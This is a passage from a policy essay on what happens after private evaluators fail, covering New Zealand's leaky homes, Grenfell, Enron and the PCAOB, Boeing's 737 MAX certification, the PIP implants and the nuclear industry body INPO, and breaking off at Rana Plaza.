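Hunn and colleagues saw the criticism of inspectors mainly as a reaction to the failure of the whole industry, including designers, builders and product makers, and did not regard poor checking as a fundamental cause of the leaks. People they interviewed generally liked having a choice between a council and a certifier. The inquiry recommended clearer guidance, better qualifications and a review of how the authority audited both groups. But Hunn and colleagues concluded that the law relied too heavily on market forces and light-handed regulation. The authority had kept a low profile, and its chief executive described it as a "toothless tiger" in its dealings with councils, according to Mold in the *New Zealand Herald*.

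Insurers ended the private certifiers' business before Parliament did. Certifiers needed insurance to keep their official approval, and in 2002 insurers began to refuse cover or exclude leaks. In October the authority closed A1 Certifiers, the second-largest certifier in Auckland, because it could not renew its policy. Laxon, also in the *Herald*, reported that A1 had no relevant claims against it, but insurers turned it down because it had inspected many buildings of the kind that leaked. Its clean record counted for little because the claims might all arrive together, as in the last section's example of a single event that exposes every false pass at once.

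A1's closure affected 5,500 building projects, many of them ordinary brick houses that nobody suspected of leaking. Councils had to take over the inspections, and Orsman reported that their lawyers were trying to work out whether the councils would also inherit liability for work A1 had already approved. Private certifiers had been handling about half of Auckland's projects. By early 2003, some certifiers estimated that their national share of inspections had fallen from half to a quarter. Laxon and Young reported that one firm was already losing business as the industry lost confidence in private inspection.

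The Building Act 2004 then required any body that issues building consents to register with the government and gain accreditation, which involves an outside assessment of its skills, staff and procedures. Private firms may apply, but they must show that they have adequate arrangements to protect consumers. When Layton wrote, about seven years later, 69 councils had registered and no private firm had. Few private certifiers could meet the consumer protection condition because it depended on insurance, and insurers no longer wanted to cover them.

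#### Who pays when the builder has gone

Councils could stay in business without commercial insurance because they could raise local taxes, which also made them the obvious party to sue. New Zealand applies joint and several liability, under which each party at fault can be made to pay for the whole loss. Suppose a court values the damage to a house at 300,000 dollars and finds the builder 80 percent at fault and the council 20 percent. If the builder has gone out of business, the council pays the full 300,000 dollars, although its share is only 60,000. Developers often wound up their companies when a project ended, so councils were frequently what Layton called the "last person standing". In 2011 the government offered owners a scheme in which it and participating councils each paid a quarter of approved repair costs. Owners who joined gave up the right to sue either of them.

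This liability gives a council a strong reason to inspect carefully, but also a reason to refuse or delay anything unusual, since its fee for a consent is tiny compared with the bill for a failure. MBIE (2026), the ministry in charge of building policy, has partly blamed the liability rules for risk-averse behaviour that slows construction and raises its cost.

In August 2025 the government announced that it would move to proportionate liability, under which each party pays only for its own share. In the example, the council would pay 60,000 dollars and the owner would lose the other 240,000 unless insurance covered it. The Building Amendment Bill, which had its first reading on 2 July 2026, would therefore require warranties for most new homes and for major renovations worth 100,000 dollars or more, and insurance for designers and engineers, according to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark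 bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026). The plan again depends on insurers, and the building minister, Chris Penk, admitted to RNZ (2025) that it was a "chicken and egg" situation because everyone wanted certainty before committing.

The government also wants to let the 69 authorities merge their consent work voluntarily. Inside Government reported plans to remove restrictions on councils that want to transfer this work to organisations that are not councils, which could return some of it to the private sector after two decades. None of this was settled by the end of 2026. Parliament rose for the election with more than 60 bills unfinished, and on 1 December Fee Langstone's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

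### England: tower blocks after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the outside through combustible cladding that contractors had installed in a recent refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures by both the private bodies that certified the materials and the public officials who approved the work.

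The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier paid by manufacturers, had issued certificates for the cladding panels and for one of the insulation products. The Inquiry found that the makers, Arconic and Kingspan, had misled the Board, and that the Board's own incompetence had allowed them to succeed. It attributed the problem to a conflict between the Board's need to attract and keep customers and its duty to investigate rigorously. This is close to a textbook case of the conflict that arises when clients pay their evaluator, though the manufacturers' dishonesty would have made the work difficult for any evaluator, however it was funded.

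Checking the building itself was a separate job, called building control. Since the 1980s developers in England had been able to choose between the local council and a private "approved inspector". At Grenfell the inspectors worked for the council, Kensington and Chelsea, and the Inquiry found that they had failed to make sure that the refurbishment met the building regulations. It also criticised the market, in which private inspectors had a commercial interest in pleasing customers, and councils had a similar interest because they could lose work to them.

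Parliament acted before the Inquiry reported. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a new Building Safety Regulator became the only building control body for higher-risk buildings in England in October 2023. These are mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A developer must get the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before residents move in. For most other buildings, developers can still choose a private firm, but firms and individual inspectors must now register with the regulator.

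The new system soon ran into delays. The target for deciding an application to build a new tower was 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions typically took well over half a year. The regulator complained that many applications lacked basic safety information, while developers said its guidance was unclear and its answers inconsistent. Both were probably right. The delays also left residents of existing blocks living behind dangerous cladding for longer, because the regulator had to approve the work to replace it.

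In June 2025 the government announced a reorganisation of the regulator. Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, took charge of its board, and the regulator recruited more staff and brought more of its engineering expertise in-house. In January 2026 it left the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency that had housed it, and became a separate body under the housing ministry. The government presented this as a step towards the single construction regulator that the Inquiry had recommended. But it declined to have that regulator test and certify products, which left the certifiers at the centre of the Inquiry's criticism outside the state. It argued that a body that both certified products and policed the system would also have a conflict of interest.

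### Capacity and the handover

A law can transfer a task on a fixed date without transferring the people who know how to do it. Germany addressed this most directly, through FISG, which gave FREP's employees the right to move to BaFin. BaFin planned a directorate of about 60 people, roughly twice as many as the two bodies had used together, and had several months to prepare to cover about 540 companies. But ESMA had judged the earlier staffing adequate, so the extra people were probably less important than the power to demand documents.

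New Zealand made no comparable arrangement. *Uncertainty and chaos outcome of govt decision*, published on Scoop in 2004, carried an industry complaint that councils had too few inspectors while the new law shut out private certifiers with good records. The complaint came from an interested party, but the problem was real. After Auckland's largest certifier, Approved Building Certifiers, collapsed that September, Auckland City Council contacted 534 of the firm's customers. In most cases the firm's files did not contain enough information, according to a council notice on Scoop. A new inspector can't see flashings or framing that a builder has already covered, so some of the old certifier's knowledge was lost when the firm collapsed.

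England's regulator had to create a new approval process while finding people to run it. It assembled a team for each application and relied heavily on inspectors and fire specialists who worked for councils, fire services and private firms. Both were scarce before the reform, and the law did not increase their numbers.

The difference in difficulty also reflects how much a public evaluator can leave unexamined. BaFin examines a sample of companies each year, and the rest can go on trading, but no tower can go up until the regulator has reached a decision on it. In a hypothetical case where 100 applications arrive each month and the staff can handle 80, the backlog reaches 240 after a year, and a new application then waits three months before anyone opens it. A staff shortage in an approval system therefore causes delays that everyone notices, while in a sampling system it mostly leads to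 missed errors, which few people notice.

### What the end of client choice does

The three reforms ended client choice to different degrees. Companies examined by FREP had never been able to choose their examiner, so the German transfer removed a voluntary first stage but kept the company audit, which the client pays for. In New Zealand and England, the reforms ended clients' choice between public and private inspectors. Inquiries in both countries had found that public inspectors behaved much like private ones while competing with them for customers.

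Giving councils a monopoly may therefore make them better at checking, even if the individual inspectors are no better than those they replace. A council can insist on another inspection or make a developer wait if the developer cannot take its business elsewhere. The 2026 proposals in New Zealand and the reorganisation in England are both attempts to speed up a public body without giving clients back the power to punish it for being strict.

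Liability also affected private certifiers and councils differently. A private certifier that could not insure against its mistakes had to close, whereas a council passed the cost to its taxpayers and continued operating. Public evaluators are therefore more durable and give victims someone to claim from, but their survival is weak evidence of their quality.

### The limits of single cases

None of these histories can show that public checking is more accurate than private checking, because they all begin with a disaster, and disasters are rare. FREP carried out more than 1,500 examinations, but most of what people know about it comes from its handling of one company. ESMA warned against applying its findings to FREP's and BaFin's other work, which it had not reviewed, and admitted that it could not fully rule out hindsight bias.

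The reforms also changed several things at once, so national totals cannot show how much the change of inspector contributed. Laxon reported that by early 2003, well before the new Building Act, Auckland councils were requiring treated timber and better drainage behind the cladding of suspect designs. Suppose that 60 in every 1,000 new homes leaked before the changes and 10 afterwards. If the timber and drainage rules alone would have cut the number to 15, the change of inspector accounts for only 5 of the 50 leaks avoided. If they would have cut it only to 40, the change of inspector accounts for 30.

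Comparing homes that councils and certifiers inspected in the same years would come closer to an answer, but could still mislead. Most of Approved Building Certifiers' sites were multi-unit developments, where leaks were most common, so its buildings could have leaked more often than a council's even if its inspectors were just as good. A fair test would have to compare similar designs built under the same rules, and allow for the possibility that developers with something to hide chose the inspector they expected to be lenient.

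## Cases in which private evaluators stayed under public supervision

Governments often respond to failures by private evaluators with public supervision, which takes far fewer officials than doing the checks and avoids a handover like the one that went badly in Auckland. But supervision leaves the original conflict of interest in place. American auditors, Boeing's certification staff and Europe's medical device certifiers are all still paid by the companies they check, so a lot depends on whether the supervisor can detect and punish bad work.

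### Company audit after Enron

US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. Enron, an energy trading company, used Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so its outside audit was partly a review of its own work.

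Enron kept debts off its balance sheet by placing them in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In November 2001 it admitted that its accounts should have included several of these partnerships. Correcting the accounts cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost 600 million dollars. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Andersen should have been honest under the 1/n calculation, because it had thousands of clients and Enron supplied well under 1 percent of its worldwide revenue of about 9 billion dollars. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his position in the firm on Enron and depended almost entirely on that one client. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees might reach 100 million dollars a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's internal experts on difficult accounting questions,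 had objected to some of Enron's transactions, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. A firm's reputation is weak protection if the people who make decisions about a client gain most of the fees and bear only a small part of the damage.

Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

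#### Why peer review missed it

Since the late 1970s the large accounting firms had reviewed each other every three years under a programme run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001. Its favourable report came out in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

Reviewers looked mainly at a firm's procedures and a sample of its audits. The programme sent audits already in litigation to a separate committee instead, so the review did not cover the Enron audit. There were only five large firms, so one that failed a competitor could expect a strict review in return, and critics pointed out that none of the five had ever failed a review. A Public Oversight Board was supposed to oversee the programme, but the profession paid for the board. In 2000 the profession refused to fund special reviews of auditors' independence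 that the board wanted to make, and the board had no power to compel payment.

#### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved to the state

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is legally a private non-profit corporation but works as a public supervisor, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules. The SEC (2026) lists the board's tasks as registering accounting firms, setting auditing standards, inspecting firms and disciplining them. The accounting profession had previously done most of this itself.

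Every year, the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the auditors, but they do not redo the audits. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality control secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year. This gives the firm a reason to correct them but withholds information from investors.

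Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a levy. The SEC (2026) approved a levy of 306 million dollars for 2026, including 280.3 million from public companies. Each company's share depends on its market value, so a company with a thousandth of the total market value pays about 280,000 dollars. The amount does not depend on which auditor the company uses or what the inspectors find, so the levy, like FREP's in Germany, is not a client-pays arrangement.

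The Act let companies keep paying their own auditors but tried to weaken the influence of the fee. Auditors may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. They may still sell other services, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. This committee, whose members must be directors independent of management, now hires the auditor and sets its pay. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, which makes it harder to build a career on one client as Duncan did.

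Companies still pay their auditors, and their audit committees can still choose another firm. Private firms also still conduct the audits and give the opinions on the accounts. Even so, statistical studies suggest that PCAOB inspections have improved audits.

Andersen's collapse left four large firms auditing most big companies, so closing another would have left many clients with almost no choice of auditor. The Act did not address this problem. When prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with the firm in 2005 instead of indicting it, and many observers thought this was partly because they feared leaving only three large firms. A supervisor of so few firms can fine them, but its threat to close one is not very believable.

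#### The KPMG leak

KPMG did badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the early 2010s. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the board's inspection staff, and he brought a list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. KPMG later got more lists through another former inspector it hired and from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and hoped for a job at the firm. Senior KPMG partners used the lists to recheck audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a partner who had been warned about an inspection of her own audit reported it. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over staff cheating on training exams.

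The leak mattered because the board inspects only a small part of a firm's work. Sampling takes less effort than inspecting everything, but it fails if the firm can tell which work the supervisor will see. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 300 of them deficient, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 15 deficient audits, or 30 percent. If the firm knows which audits were chosen and repairs 12 of the 15, the inspectors find 3, or 6 percent. The firm now looks much better, although about 285 of its remaining 950 audits are still deficient.

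It is also hard to prevent by hiring different people. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Amerikaanse accountancytoezichthouder laat zich niet zonder slag of stoot opheffen* (2025) reports that the board's 480 inspectors had on average 22 years of professional experience, ten of them in public accounting. Someone who has never audited a bank would struggle to inspect a bank's audit. The same background makes inspectors and firms attractive to each other.

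#### Attempts to abolish the board

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to give the PCAOB's work to the SEC. A House committee approved the idea on 30 April, according to Mondaq's *House Committee Votes to Abolish Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2025), and the full House included it in a tax bill in May. Slack-Jorgensen (2025) reported in *House Tax Bill Proposes Dismantling of PCAOB, Shifting Oversight to SEC* that the SEC would have had one year to take over.

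A merger could have been a modest change, because the SEC already controlled the board's membership and budget. But the proposals would also have cut off funding for the board's work. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the House draft would have ended the levy. The Senate's version would have transferred the board's functions to the SEC and forbidden it to spend money on them. A group of academics complained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* (2025) that this would leave the auditors of public companies without oversight. Supporters presented the plan as a way to reduce the federal deficit. The CFA Institute, a body of investment professionals, called this a contrivance.

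Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, argued that the SEC would need years to rebuild the inspection programme and would not automatically inherit the agreements allowing inspections in more than 50 jurisdictions. She was defending her own institution, but Ho's *Former Board Members Speak out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB* reports that six former board members also warned of serious harm. Lofchie's *House Financial Services Committee Advances Bills to Restructure SEC* says that the transfer was blocked by the Senate's Byrd Rule, a procedural rule that keeps provisions not mainly about the budget out of budget reconciliation bills.

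A second attempt began on 18 June 2026 with H.R. 9329, an ordinary bill that does not face that obstacle. It would close the board two years after becoming law and give its work to a new office under the SEC's chief accountant. This version answers some of the earlier objections. It would keep the levy and the agreements with foreign regulators, according to *Section-by-Section*, a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Ann Wagner. But the SEC would set the new office's budget, and there would be no separate board to object if a future SEC chairman wanted easier inspections. The committee approved the bill 28 to 23, on party lines. According to FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026), it went onto the House calendar on 3 September. It still needed to pass both chambers.

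Meanwhile, the SEC has been shrinking the board without a new law. It approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent below the previous year's, with a 52 percent pay cut for the chairman. The board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 during the year, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. For 2027, the board has approved a budget of $350 million, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12 percent less than in 2025.

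In January 2026 the SEC also appointed three new members to the PCAOB and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY and may well know where audits go wrong. Some of the changes since then would reduce outside pressure on the large firms. In June the board proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

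A board member said in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that inspectors would focus more on firms' quality control systems. This is reasonable because a fault in the system can spoil hundreds of audits, while a fault in one audit may be bad luck. But Deloitte also approved Andersen's system. The new approach will probably work only if inspectors still check enough individual audit files to see whether the system does what the firm claims.

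Enforcement may be moving to the SEC, which began recruiting for a new group on auditor misconduct in March 2026. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reads this as a sign that the board is losing its role as the main enforcer. The shift could help in some ways, because the law makes the board keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC has no such restriction. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, observed that firms drag out the board's cases because they are confidential. The board is still reorganising its own enforcement staff, though, and created five specialised units on 10 November (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

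At the end of 2026, the PCAOB still inspects auditors and has a plan that runs to 2030. It has less money and leaders chosen to be less burdensome, and the bill to abolish it is still pending.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on people outside the government for aircraft checks since long before the 737 MAX. Under its current system, it authorises companies to set up units that carry out certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. Boeing employs the unit's members, so this is first-party evaluation with legal force. The members depend on Boeing for their jobs, whereas an auditor dismissed by one client still has others.

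Aircraft certification includes a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the safety rules, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The 737 MAX crashes began with a problem in the design, which the type certificate covers.

#### What investigators found

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. False readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

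The FAA had delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the aircraft was developed. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's assessment of it was adequate.

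In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported cases in which Boeing employees with delegated authority, whose legal duty was to the FAA, knew of problems and did not pass them on. The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among employees with this authority who responded, 39 percent had felt undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision.

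Some of the fault lay outside the delegated unit. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked, and as a result the training materials did not mention MCAS. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. Delegation made it easier for the FAA to miss the problem, but a fully public check that relied on Boeing's description of MCAS could have missed it too.

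#### The 2020 Act

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to make the delegated staff answer more to the FAA and less to their employer. The FAA must approve the people who join a unit like Boeing's and give them an adviser at the agency. A company that interferes with their work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The agency may not delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has examined the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

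These rules, especially the last two, closely match the MCAS failure. They do less about wages and promotion, which Boeing still controls. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect members from retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible.

The FAA also could not realistically take back all the work. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, puts the agency's certification engineers at roughly 400, compared with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Most of Boeing's engineers do not certify anything, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the agency would still need to hire many people away from the industry it supervises.

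#### Who signs for each aircraft

In November 2019, with the 737 MAX grounded, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In 2022 it did the same for the 787, after production faults that included gaps in the fuselage. FAA inspectors then issued the final certificate for every new aircraft of both models. This transferred the check from Boeing to the state, but the check would not have prevented the MCAS crashes, because the flaw was in the design and those aircraft had largely been built to it.

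FAA officials first tried to return the authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for the decision and had based the case for the 787 on three inspections. The plan stopped in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. The FAA had issued that aircraft's final certificate, but an official inspecting a finished aircraft has little chance of noticing missing bolts behind an interior wall. Who issues the certificate may therefore matter less than who oversees the assembly.

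The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. The FAA said that over eight months the findings on production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. On 17 July 2026 it announced that Boeing could issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. FAA inspectors continue to audit production and observe critical assembly work. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the inspectors would now spend more time on the earlier stages of manufacturing.

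Alternating weeks allowed a better test than most regulators manage, because Boeing and the FAA certified aircraft from the same factories in the same months. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. The trial could also reveal little about rare defects. If each side certified 200 aircraft and one aircraft in 1,000 had a serious hidden fault, each side would receive an average of 0.2 faulty aircraft. Most trials of this size would therefore find none, even if one side was much worse at spotting them.

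Boeing has regained the final check on each aircraft and still pays the evaluators. The FAA renewed the general authorisation of Boeing's unit for three years in May 2025, before this change. It has kept its stronger powers over the delegated staff and over critical design features.

### Medical devices after the PIP implants

The European Union has no agency that approves medical devices before sale. Manufacturers instead hire certifiers, which EU law calls "notified bodies", for all devices except simple, low-risk items such as bandages. Most certifiers are private companies. National authorities license them, and a certificate from any one of them allows a device to be sold in every member state.

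Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. From 2001 it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. A British government review later found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, although it did not find that the gel was toxic. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it before the auditors came.

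TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had any implants tested. Comparing the firm's purchases with its sales might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

#### Whether the certifier has to pay

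PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. A German patient's case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the rules had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The court also ruled that each country's law would determine whether patients could claim compensation.

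National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that patient's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had cause for suspicion. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a certifier could in principle be liable and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, an appeal court had cleared the company in 2015, but the highest civil court set that ruling aside in 2018. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021.

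Under the reasoning of the 2017 European ruling, a certifier that checked less was less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. This is a poor incentive for a certifier paid by the manufacturer. The threat of liability in France encourages certifiers to check more, but liability can also make private checking uninsurable, as New Zealand's certifiers found.

#### Making the certifiers qualify again

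The EU responded with Regulation 2017/745, which began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. It required every certifier to apply again for its licence. Experts from the European Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing each applicant, which makes it harder for one lenient country to license a weak certifier for the whole Union. Certifiers must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and must test samples. For some of the riskiest devices, a public panel of experts also comments on the certifier's assessment of the clinical evidence.

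Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier, but they may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose any earlier application that they withdrew or that a certifier refused. These rules address the kind of shopping that Skreta and Veldkamp described among bond issuers. Public authorities gained more control over who may certify and how, but private certifiers still decide whether to issue a certificate.

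The immediate result was a shortage of certifiers. Europe had about 80 at the time of the PIP scandal, but only 20 were licensed under the new regulation when it took effect. The number has since risen to about 50. Devices already on sale also needed new certificates under the stricter rules. By October 2022, certifiers had received more than 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* attributes the backlog to limited certifier capacity, unclear guidance and the lack of an exemption for existing devices, and reports that the cost led some companies to reconsider selling in Europe.

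The EU extended the deadlines in March 2023 because hospitals were at risk of running short of devices. Higher-risk devices now have until the end of 2027 and lower-risk ones until the end of 2028, if the manufacturer applied in time. The extension probably prevented some harm to patients. It also lets devices certified under the old system stay on sale more than a decade after the EU decided that system was inadequate.

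#### The reform now under way

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to make the regulation less demanding. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and certifiers would instead review them periodically according to risk. Certifiers would conduct routine audits once every two years and could regularly do so remotely (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, 2026). Some devices would move into a lower risk class. Fewer and shorter assessments should give certifiers more time for new products, and the old assessment cycle may have added little for long-established devices with good safety records.

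The PIP case makes remote audits a stranger choice. The factory deceived auditors who were on site by clearing a few drums out of sight, and this kind of deception is easier when auditors see only what a camera points at. Remote auditing seems a safer way to save on reviewing documents than on checking what goes into the product.

The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It supports the simplification and wants some device updates to no longer require a complete reassessment, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. It would also halve certifiers' fees for small companies whose devices treat children or rare diseases. The lower fees would help those companies if a certifier accepts them, but a certifier with a long queue earns more from customers that pay full price. The 2017 rules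 and the extended deadlines remain in force until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

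## Cases in which the state did not take over

Some of the best-known replacements for failed evaluators came from outside government. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American power companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions hired their own engineers to inspect factories. Credit rating agencies, however, were not replaced after the 2008 financial crisis, and the issuers whose securities they rated continued to pay them.

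### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though little radiation was released. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but corrected it. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

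The United States already had a public evaluator for reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but it was partly responsible for the failure because it had concentrated on licensing new plants and left known safety problems unresolved for years. The NRC kept its powers and wrote stricter rules. The power companies then added their own checks by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that some people now suggest as a model for an AI industry body. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that runs a US nuclear plant has been a member since the start.

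Rees judged INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, which drew on more than a hundred interviews. The title refers to the companies' shared fate, since another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. For example, if an accident cost the plant's owner $5 billion and each of 26 other companies $500 million, the others would lose $13 billion in total, so together they would have more at stake in the plant's safety than its owner. The accounting firms that reviewed each other before Enron had much less reason to be strict, because a competitor's collapse would also send them new clients.

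INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. In 2007 a team had 15 to 20 members, some on loan from other power companies. The team watches the staff at work, tests control-room crews on a simulator, and compares what it sees with standards that are often stricter than the law. It then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced) and gives the rating to the company's chief executive. INPO also showed chief executives one another's ratings at an annual meeting, which embarrassed those with the worst ratings.

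INPO's inspections have become lighter for good plants. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a chapter by INPO, says that full reviews by 18 to 25 people now alternate with smaller visits. Smaller visits have a basic team of four, and INPO adds more people if a plant is doing badly. This saves effort, but it relies on INPO spotting a decline between visits, largely from data that the plants supply.

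#### The insurer and the regulator

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a company or close a plant. Its heaviest penalty is to suspend a member, which it had never done by 2007. The threat is serious because a suspended company could lose the insurance it needs to operate legally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides it. The power companies own that insurer, and it reads INPO's reports for anything that might make a plant uninsurable.

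INPO's influence also depends on the regulator. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then gave the owner's board a damning account of the company's management, which helped to remove its two top executives in early 1988.

The NRC was not always a strong backstop. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Washington watchdog group POGO complained that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing across at least 62 plants. INPO was inspecting the same plants, so the complaint, if fair, counts against both bodies.

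Nuclear plants became safer. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most plants had none. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier level. These figures come from INPO, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to its work rather than to the NRC's stricter rules or the companies' wish to keep their plants running. INPO and the NRC also both missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry and had every plant's managers study it.

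#### The objection to secrecy

INPO's members must keep its reports confidential, so people who live near a plant can't find out how INPO rated it. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that INPO had given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them.

The argument for secrecy, which is plausible, is that plant staff speak more freely to colleagues from other plants if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The secrecy has limits. If INPO learns of a violation that a company has not reported, it makes sure the NRC hears of it. NRC staff can also watch some inspections if the plant agrees.

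Showing INPO's ratings to chief executives and an insurer with billions at risk may be enough to make plants safer. But executives of the inspected companies run INPO's board, and outsiders cannot see the ratings, so they cannot test whether INPO is too lenient or whether plants rated 1 have fewer accidents than plants rated 3.

### Garment factories after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and the shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their staff back to work.

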